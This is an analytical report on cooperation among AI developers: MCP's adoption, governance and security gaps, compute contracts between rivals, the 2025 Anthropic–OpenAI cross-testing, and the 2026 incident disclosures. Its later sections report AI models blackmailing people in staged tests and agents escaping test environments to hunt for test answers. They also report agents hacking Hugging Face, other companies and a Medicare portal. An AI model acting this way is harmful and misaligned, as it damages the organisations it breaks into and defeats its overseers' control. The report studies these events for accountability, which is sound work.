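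4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the location.
5. The server looks up the weather and returns "72°F" and "Partly cloudy". The client hands this to the model, which writes the answer.

None of these steps depends on who made the model, so a weather server written for Claude also works for ChatGPT. In the July 2026 version, each request also includes the protocol version and the client's abilities. The project made this change so that a busy service can spread requests over many identical servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

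### From one company to most of the industry

Anthropic released the protocol with software kits for programmers and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. The payments company Block was among the first to use it. TechCrunch reported OpenAI's adoption on 25 March 2025 and Google's on 9 April, according to the references in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*.

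On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. At that point, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project counted 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits and 10,000 active servers.

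By July 2026 the downloads were close to half a billion a month. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but actual use has also grown quickly. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through the protocol in August 2026 as in January, according to @IT's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート* (2026), a Japanese trade report.

In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for building agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), and all three use the protocol. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that the platforms share almost nothing else. Huawei's runs on the company's own processors and contains no components from Western companies. The standard has spread among these companies even though they have no common government.

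### Why nobody had to enforce it

Suppose M applications each need to work with N tools. If every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, so developers write only M + N programs. For 6 applications and 500 tools, that is 506 programs instead of 3,000. The maker of a new tool writes one server instead of six connectors, and the developer of a seventh application can connect to all 500 tools by writing one client.

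This count also suggests why Anthropic gave the protocol away. With a single application the two figures are N and N + 1, so a protocol that only Anthropic used would have saved no work. With two applications, it saves work once there are three or more tools.

OpenAI might have preferred its own design in March 2025, but it would then have had to persuade tool makers to write a second server for every tool. Because it adopted the Model Context Protocol instead, it had to build only one client to use the existing servers.

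If OpenAI abandoned the protocol, it would have to write hundreds of connectors itself, or ask hundreds of tool makers to write them, while its rivals carried on as before. The temptation payoff T is therefore lower than the reward R, so the standard needs no enforcer. Patience doesn't matter, because leaving brings no early gain to weigh against later losses. The detection lag that ruined the pacing agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't matter either, because a company that left in secret would gain nothing before it was found out.

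The count overstates the saving somewhat, since few applications would have connected to every tool. Connectors are also getting easier to write. Anthropic noted in 2024 that its model at the time could build servers quickly, and the models of late 2026 are much better at programming, so a developer would lose less by leaving the protocol now than in 2025. It would still lose the benefit of the work that tool owners put into keeping their servers up to date.

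The protocol also enforces only the rules that break a connection when ignored. Under the specification, a server may label content to show whom it is for and how important it is, but a client that ignores these labels still works. In their November 2026 roadmap, the maintainers admit that most implementers have not adopted the labels and may not know what they are for (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

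### Who decides what the standard contains

A developer that cannot easily leave a standard has reason to care who writes it. The project announced at the time of the donation that "For MCP little changes", and this was accurate on technical questions. The foundation's board decides on money, membership and new projects, and leaves the content of the protocol to its maintainers.

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on proposals. Both leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Soria Parra invented the protocol with a colleague. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced Delimarsky's promotion in April, four months after the donation.

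The core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Clare Liguori of AWS and, since January, Kurtis Van Gent of Google Cloud, according to the *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*. They serve as individuals, since no company has a reserved seat. Liguori joined in the same month that Delimarsky was promoted, so Anthropic's rivals gained influence while Anthropic kept final authority over decisions.

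The donation had more effect on how the governance rules can be changed. Only the lead maintainers can propose an amendment, which then needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, a legal entity of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic therefore cannot rewrite the rules alone. The core maintainers' vote is a weaker check than LF Projects' approval, because the lead maintainers choose the core maintainers.

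The licence also protects rivals, because it lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately. If Anthropic's employees vetoed something that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all wanted, those three could continue with their own version and take most of the applications with them. One company acting alone could not do this, for the same reason that it cannot leave the standard. So Anthropic's power over the standard is limited by what its rivals would be willing to do jointly. That power also covers only the text of the specification, and Anthropic has no say over who uses the protocol or for what.

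Google released its own Agent-to-Agent protocol in the same month that it adopted Anthropic's MCP. Google's protocol covers how agents hand tasks to one another, while MCP covers how an agent reaches its tools. Google gave its protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and by April 2026 more than 150 organisations backed it, including AWS and Microsoft.

The division of labour between the two protocols is becoming less clear. The first priority in the MCP roadmap is support for tasks that run for minutes, with servers reporting back when they finish. If the server has an agent behind it, this is hard to distinguish from handing a task to another agent. But the pressure to settle on one protocol is weak. If all 6 applications and all 500 tools in the example had to support both, developers would write 1,012 pieces of software, about a third of the 3,000 needed to connect each application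 to each tool separately. Huawei already provides kits for both.

### Security, where the benefit falls on others

The Model Context Protocol's specification contains safety rules, but a server whose author ignores them will still connect. Under the rules, servers must control access and check the inputs they receive, and applications should let a person refuse a tool call. A weather server that lets anyone in, however, answers questions just as well as one that checks who is asking. Mohiuddin, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, states that the specification has no binding security requirements, but that is too strong for the July 2026 text.

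Many authors do ignore them. In July 2026 Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 working servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them. Of those, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, the usual system for granting one service limited access to another, and the tests uncovered 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Some of these servers may be open on purpose, as a public weather service could be. But Padilla also found 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the server's machine with no access control, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that on purpose. Such tools put the machines' owners at risk too, so some of these failures must come from haste or ignorance rather than neglect of other people's safety.

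Reputation is unlikely to help much, because a record of bad conduct is of little use against a server that no longer exists. Padilla found that 41.6 per cent of the confirmed servers were gone three days later.

Servers that stay may change without anyone noticing. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the project's public registry, where programmers list servers for others to install. A scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of weakness and flagged 11.1 per cent as having a serious one. Kraishan checked 294 of the warnings by hand and found that only 165 were right. The corrected figure is about 7.6 per cent.

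Kraishan then compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. In 40.6 per cent of cases the server's description or destination had changed while its identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes are probably routine, since a company that switches hosting provider would be counted too. But a user who has already approved a tool can't tell a routine change from a hostile one. The registry keeps no record of what a server's tools do, and the protocol does not alert users when a server moves. Kraishan recommends that applications remember the version a user approved, though those that do would have to interrupt their users whenever something changes.

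In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over who should fix a security risk in Anthropic's MCP kits. OX Security, which sells protection against such flaws, reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the kits start a server on the user's own machine with whatever command the application supplies. If the application lets outsiders influence that command, they can run their own programs there. OX Security wanted Anthropic to restrict the commands in the kits, which would have protected every product built on them. Anthropic declined, described the behaviour as expected, and left the checks to the developers of each product. OX Security went to those developers one by one, and its list of ten flaws showed three as patched.

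Anthropic has a reasonable case. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* argued that an attacker who supplies both the command and the server could put the malicious code in the server instead. That seems right for servers that users install from a marketplace, but less convincing where the attacker can alter only the command. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic still maintains the kits, although the protocol now belongs to the foundation.

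In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Stanley worries that thousands of servers copy the same risky patterns, so many organisations could fail in the same way. But a fix to a widely used kit also reaches everyone who updates it.

The maintainers have made such repairs. The July 2026 release tightened the login procedure, for instance by tying a client's credentials to the service that issued them. Other responses have been voluntary. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved the guidance in its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that January. In September the foundation introduced a 250-dollar exam that covers risk controls, though it certifies engineers rather than servers.

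The developers of the big AI applications could do more than any of these measures. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused to connect to servers without a proper login, server owners would have to add one or lose most of their users. But an application that did this alone would lose more than nine in ten of the servers in Padilla's test, while its rivals kept them. Each developer therefore has a reason to stay lax, a prisoner's dilemma that does not arise with the interface itself. Business customers may help solve this, because a company that worries about its own data has reason to pay for a stricter application. The project already has an optional extension that lets employers manage which servers their staff can use.

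## Compute contracts between competitors

A rival can adopt the Model Context Protocol without taking anything away from Anthropic, but two companies cannot use the same chip at the same moment. Developers still buy a great deal of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run their models, from companies that sell competing models.

Anthropic had to disclose its contracts before it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. By then it had committed to pay suppliers about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

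### Who makes the chips and who rents them out

Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that most developers rely on, and AMD sells a competing line. Google designs its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Anthropic uses or has ordered all four. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the TPUs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, and it also makes the other three designers' leading chips. Anthropic warned investors that new plants outside Taiwan may not reduce this dependence much in the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

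Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity. The biggest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together receive well over half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Smaller firms such as Nscale and Lambda rent out Nvidia's chips, as SpaceX has since May 2026. SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026.

OpenAI buys from companies that also back its competitors. In October 2025 it promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. Within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, then Anthropic's main cloud provider. OpenAI is also designing a chip with Broadcom and has agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*.

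### What Anthropic buys from its rivals

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus. Four of the suppliers sell models that compete with Claude. The table uses the higher Google minimum from a November amendment, which Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The investment figures come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

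| Supplier | Own model | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Up to $40bn pledged | At least $121.3bn, to 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Nova | At least $13bn, and up to $20bn more | At least $110.0bn, to 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | MAI | Up to $5bn pledged | At least $44.9bn, to 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches or fails to deliver |
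| SpaceX | Grok | None reported | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Its largest commitment is to Broadcom, which has no competing model. Anthropic will pay about $161.2 billion in rent for TPU equipment, so it depends on Google's chip design well beyond its contract with Google. TPUs account for just over half of the roughly $800 billion total that Tom's Hardware calculated.

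Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it, resells Claude to its cloud customers and owns part of the company. Parameter puts the stake at about 14 per cent, citing reports rather than a statement from either company. The stake gives Google little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Google's and Amazon's shares are in this class.

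Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both of the leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft and Nvidia also joined Google and Broadcom in buying a further $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the listing.

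SpaceX is the most unexpected of the suppliers. On 12 February 2026 Musk accused Claude of bias against several groups and called this "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Both sides had practical reasons. Anthropic was short of capacity and used the deal to double some of its customers' usage limits the same day (Anthropic, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

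Anthropic's contract to rent compute from SpaceX grew quickly. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May prospectus, which gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. In October, Anthropic put the figure at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the compute (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Google is also renting from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 (IBTimes UK, *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*). By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from these two customers (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

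### What a cut-off would cost the supplier

A supplier that cuts off a rival loses the rent and frightens its other customers, but it may win some of the rival's sales for its own model. Suppose the rival rents capacity for $36 billion a year, close to what SpaceX will charge Anthropic at full delivery, and the contract has two years left. Without the capacity, the rival would lose $100 billion of sales over those two years. The supplier would win some share of those sales at a 50% profit margin, so winning all of them would be worth $50 billion.

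The cost depends on how easily the supplier can find another tenant. In a slack market, the capacity might stand empty for three months, and the new tenant might want 10 per cent off to compensate for the risk of the same treatment, as might existing customers who pay the supplier another $12 billion a year. In a shortage, it might stand empty for one month, and nobody would be in a position to ask for a discount.

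| Cost of the cut-off over two years | Slack market | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Rent lost while the capacity is empty | $9.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Discount to the new tenant | $6.3bn | 0 |
| Discount to other customers | $2.4bn | 0 |
| Total | $17.7bn | $3.0bn |
| Share of the rival's lost sales needed to break even | 35% | 6% |

So trade restrains a supplier well only when compute is plentiful, and in 2026 it was short. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX was explaining why it did not have to file the contracts, so it had a motive to play down its dependence on Anthropic. Three months later one customer was supplying 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, thinks it very likely that the customer was Anthropic, as Bloomberg had reported.

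On these numbers, the dangerous supplier is one with a strong model of its own and a right to leave. Google has a strong model, but its contract with Anthropic is mostly non-cancellable. Google is also a shareholder. If a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value of about a trillion dollars by a tenth, a 14 per cent stake would lose some $14 billion. SpaceX can leave, but its model, Grok, is weak, so few customers who lost Claude would be likely to choose it. The head of SpaceX's AI division told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic. Anthropic would be less protected if Grok improved.

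A supplier can earn more by threatening to cut off a rival than by doing it. In the example, raising the rent by 20 per cent would bring in an extra $14.4 billion over two years with no empty racks, while cutting the rival off during a shortage and winning a tenth of its lost sales would leave the supplier only $2 billion ahead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that SpaceX could use its exit right to ask for two or three times the current price. According to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*, Musk answered that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue will drop if compute becomes cheap.

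He is right about the contract, but the timing favours SpaceX at first. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, and much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's arrives later. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an analysts' meeting circulated online with the claim that Anthropic would not extend the contract past mid-2027. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company had given notice.

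Trade has one advantage over a pacing agreement: a customer knows immediately when its supplier cuts it off, because its machines stop. Subtler mistreatment is harder to detect. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity.

Broadcom has gone further than the others by putting up something like the hostage in Williamson's theory. A TPU suits fewer users than an Nvidia chip, so a lender left with TPUs would have trouble renting them out. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 per cent of the debt and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News'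 *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. This guarantee reassures the lenders and gives Broadcom a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business.

Only Musk has tied supply to safety. In May he wrote that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity", though the formal announcement contained no such clause (Fortune, 2026). A supplier that refused compute to reckless developers could in principle act partly as a regulator. But in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumes that Musk, who sells a competing model, would alone decide what counts as harm. From the spring of 2027, SpaceX will be able to give notice for any reason, so Musk won't need to cite harm.

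### When Anthropic refused to sell

Anthropic has itself cut off customers who buy its models. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf, whose product let programmers choose among several developers' models, lost most of its direct access to Claude. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned the shortage of compute. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other providers and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. In July, OpenAI's purchase fell through and Google hired Mohan. Another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business, which then regained access to Claude.

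Two months after the Windsurf dispute, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms by using its coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice, and called the decision disappointing because its models remained available to Anthropic. OpenAI did not cut Anthropic off in return, and Anthropic promised to keep OpenAI's access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

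In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in China or other countries where it does not sell Claude. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a few per cent of Anthropic's $4.59 billion revenue that year. The Chinese developer Zhipu promptly offered to help Claude's former customers move to its own models.

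There is little evidence of lasting damage to Anthropic's reputation as a seller. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times higher than a year earlier, and in April 2026 it felt able to stop covering outside tools such as OpenClaw under its standard subscriptions, a change ITPro describes. Growth that fast could hide some lost business. The refusals may also have worried few customers, because most do not expect OpenAI or a Chinese company to buy them. A refused customer also loses much less than a developer that has to vacate a data centre, because a programmer can switch models in an afternoon.

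### Ties that could speed up the race

The same contracts can also be read as encouraging racing. Some of Anthropic's financing terms get worse if it grows too slowly. Under a March 2026 deal, it can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to pay for leases, at 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the debt into shares at a 15 per cent discount. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Its use of the TPU capacity it ordered in April also depends on its continued commercial performance, according to Verdict. A developer with terms like these that slowed down for safety and lost sales could also face higher interest and lose access to compute.

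The minimum payments discourage a pause in training less than they seem to. Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, whether or not it pauses. But in the first half of 2026, at least two-thirds of its compute went to training, research and internal use, and customers wanted more than it could serve. As long as that excess demand lasts, it could sell much of the capacity that a pause freed.

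Rented chips also move from weaker developers to stronger ones. Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI was reportedly using less than half of the capacity at its Memphis site, and chips that sat idle there now run Claude. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so speeding up the leader increases the risk even if a weaker firm drops out.

It is less clear whether these ties weaken competition. In August Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and in November SpaceX disbanded the team behind its image generator, according to IBTimes UK, which also reports that he cares more about revenue per chip than about performance benchmarks. But recent price cuts suggest that developers still compete. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September, according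 to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article reports the International Monetary Fund's fear that if AI earns less than expected, share prices, debts and promised revenue would all suffer together. Askell and colleagues argue that shared losses can favour cooperation, but this loss would come from selling too little AI, so the risk of it pushes developers to sell more.

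Competition authorities looked at several of these partnerships when they were much smaller. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and it also declined to investigate Amazon's stake. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control, so it had no grounds for a merger inquiry. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the investors had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. They warned that this could make it harder to switch suppliers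 and could give the investors sensitive information about their rivals, but they accused no one of breaking the law.

In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice first asked the court to make Google sell its shares in AI developers. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

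## Testing each other's models and disclosing incidents

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house safety tests on models the other was selling, and they published the results in parallel on 27 August. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August, just after the tests finished, but promised to keep it open for safety testing.

### The exchange of 2025

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all through the public interfaces that programmers pay to use. The only special arrangement for access was that each company relaxed some of the filters that sit outside a model and block dangerous requests, because they would have interfered with the tests. The companies also shared their findings with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

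OpenAI (2025) tested obedience to instructions, resistance to trickery, factual accuracy and scheming. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all guarded a secret password perfectly, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's orders conflicted with the developer's. To test resistance to trickery, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. On questions of fact, without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. To test scheming, OpenAI staged 13 situations in which a model could gain by breaking a promise or lying about its work, and ran each 100 times. It found almost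 no difference between the Claude models and its own.

At Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude play the user in long conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without knowing which company's model it was judging. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* rates o3 and o4-mini as well behaved as Claude overall, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattering its users. o3 refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of the extreme cases the researchers tried, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. In a staged scenario that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

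Several generations of newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores are now of historical interest only. Both companies warned at the time against using them to rank the models. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, almost certainly because of this set-up. Anthropic also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to alter the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had written most of its scheming scenarios to trip up its own smaller models, not Claude.

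OpenAI corrected a grading error in Anthropic's favour, and Anthropic rated o3 above some of its own models, so neither used the results as an advertisement. This may be partly because each held embarrassing material about the other and could have retaliated. But the tests covered only models already on sale, so they could not have revealed work that a rival was hiding before release. Such hidden work causes the agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model to break down.

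OpenAI hoped the exercise would be a model for the industry. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic expected such close coordination to remain a small part of their safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and depends on knowing another company's models well. They preferred to publish their test materials so that anyone could run them. When both companies needed an outside opinion in 2026, they went to independent evaluators such as METR.

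### The Frontier Model Forum

The exchange involved two companies and a few weeks of work. A more permanent arrangement dates from 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined later, after showing that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making them safer (Frontier Model Forum). The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies and does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

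In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It is voluntary, and it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards)
- threats, such as evidence about who is trying to break into or manipulate a model
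- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control

Developers have good reason to share the first two kinds. OpenAI's tests showed that one simple way of rewording a question fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and was also the most effective trick against Claude, so a warning from one company is useful to others. The sender gives up little by sharing it, and also has an interest in preventing a scandal at another developer, which could bring regulation on all of them.

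A company has more to lose by sharing news of a dangerous capability, because rivals learn how far ahead it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, which reported on the first year, said that members had shared the information the agreement covers. Its examples included vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but no capabilities.

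The update has no figures and does not name the company behind any contribution. Outsiders can see who the members are, what the agreement covers and that some sharing has taken place, but not how often a member shares, whether one of them takes much more than it gives, or whether a warning ever led anyone to change a model. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described members using the Forum against companies that copy their models, and the Forum also refused to comment on that.

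Because of this secrecy, the public cannot tell a company that shares generously from one that shares nothing, so the Forum can do little for a member's reputation outside the group. In May 2026, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treated voluntary sharing and incident reporting as separate matters and called for clearer protections to encourage companies to share. Its members had a lot to report that July.

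### The disclosures of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. At the time, the company could not tell whose agent it was, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities with their usual safeguards off, and they had escaped from a closed environment and searched for the answers to the test.

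OpenAI's first account left out what data the agents had reached and how long they had been inside, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. OpenAI and Hugging Face also described the route of the attack differently. Within days, other AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI for details, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face then released a 23-page report, which Forlini's next article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted with OpenAI's shorter disclosure.

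A full technical report followed on 26 August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI also admitted that it had missed warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the people on duty let the test continue. About a month before that, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists some of the consequences. OpenAI delayed a new model, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In September it also paused the training of its most capable models.

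Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. It notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. In one case a model took several hundred rows of data from a company, and in another it published harmful software that ran on 15 real machines. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

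Anthropic published that first account quickly, and it was favorable to the company. In it, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment more than the models and listed how OpenAI's case differed. In September Anthropic retracted part of this account. It now considered the models reckless and inclined to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and it conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR to review. The first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. A second search of some 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

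Meta's case became public on 5 August, when The Information published an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed the same day that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a "full retrospective" later. In a letter about the case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

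Google disclosed its incident after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirming in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests in May. According to the news report that Willison (2026) quotes, the testing firm, Irregular, was also involved in the other three developers' incidents.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | 21 July | Up to 3 weeks |
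| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | September | About 8 months |
| Google, three companies | May | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | September | About 3 months |

The time between an incident and its disclosure is a poor guide to a developer's honesty. Anthropic's gap was the longest because for months nobody had looked for incidents, but it published its first three cases within a week of finding them. OpenAI's gap was the shortest, but it had the least choice about disclosing, because the victim had already caught the intruder and gone to the authorities.

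The cases also raise doubt about how well the Forum works. All four developers are members, and its list of concerns includes both hacking and models acting on their own. Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted its search, so any private warning about what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June evidently did not. Because the developers shared a contractor, an early alert from any of the four might have spared the others, though in January Anthropic did not know it had anything to report.

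### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

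OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activity since July. On 28 July it announced that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach and would keep notifying the owners of affected services. The claim about severity may have been accurate, since the direct effects in Australia were minor. But either OpenAI took until September to find a breach of a government health system, or it found the breach earlier and did not tell that government. In either case, the risk to OpenAI's reputation did not help Australia.

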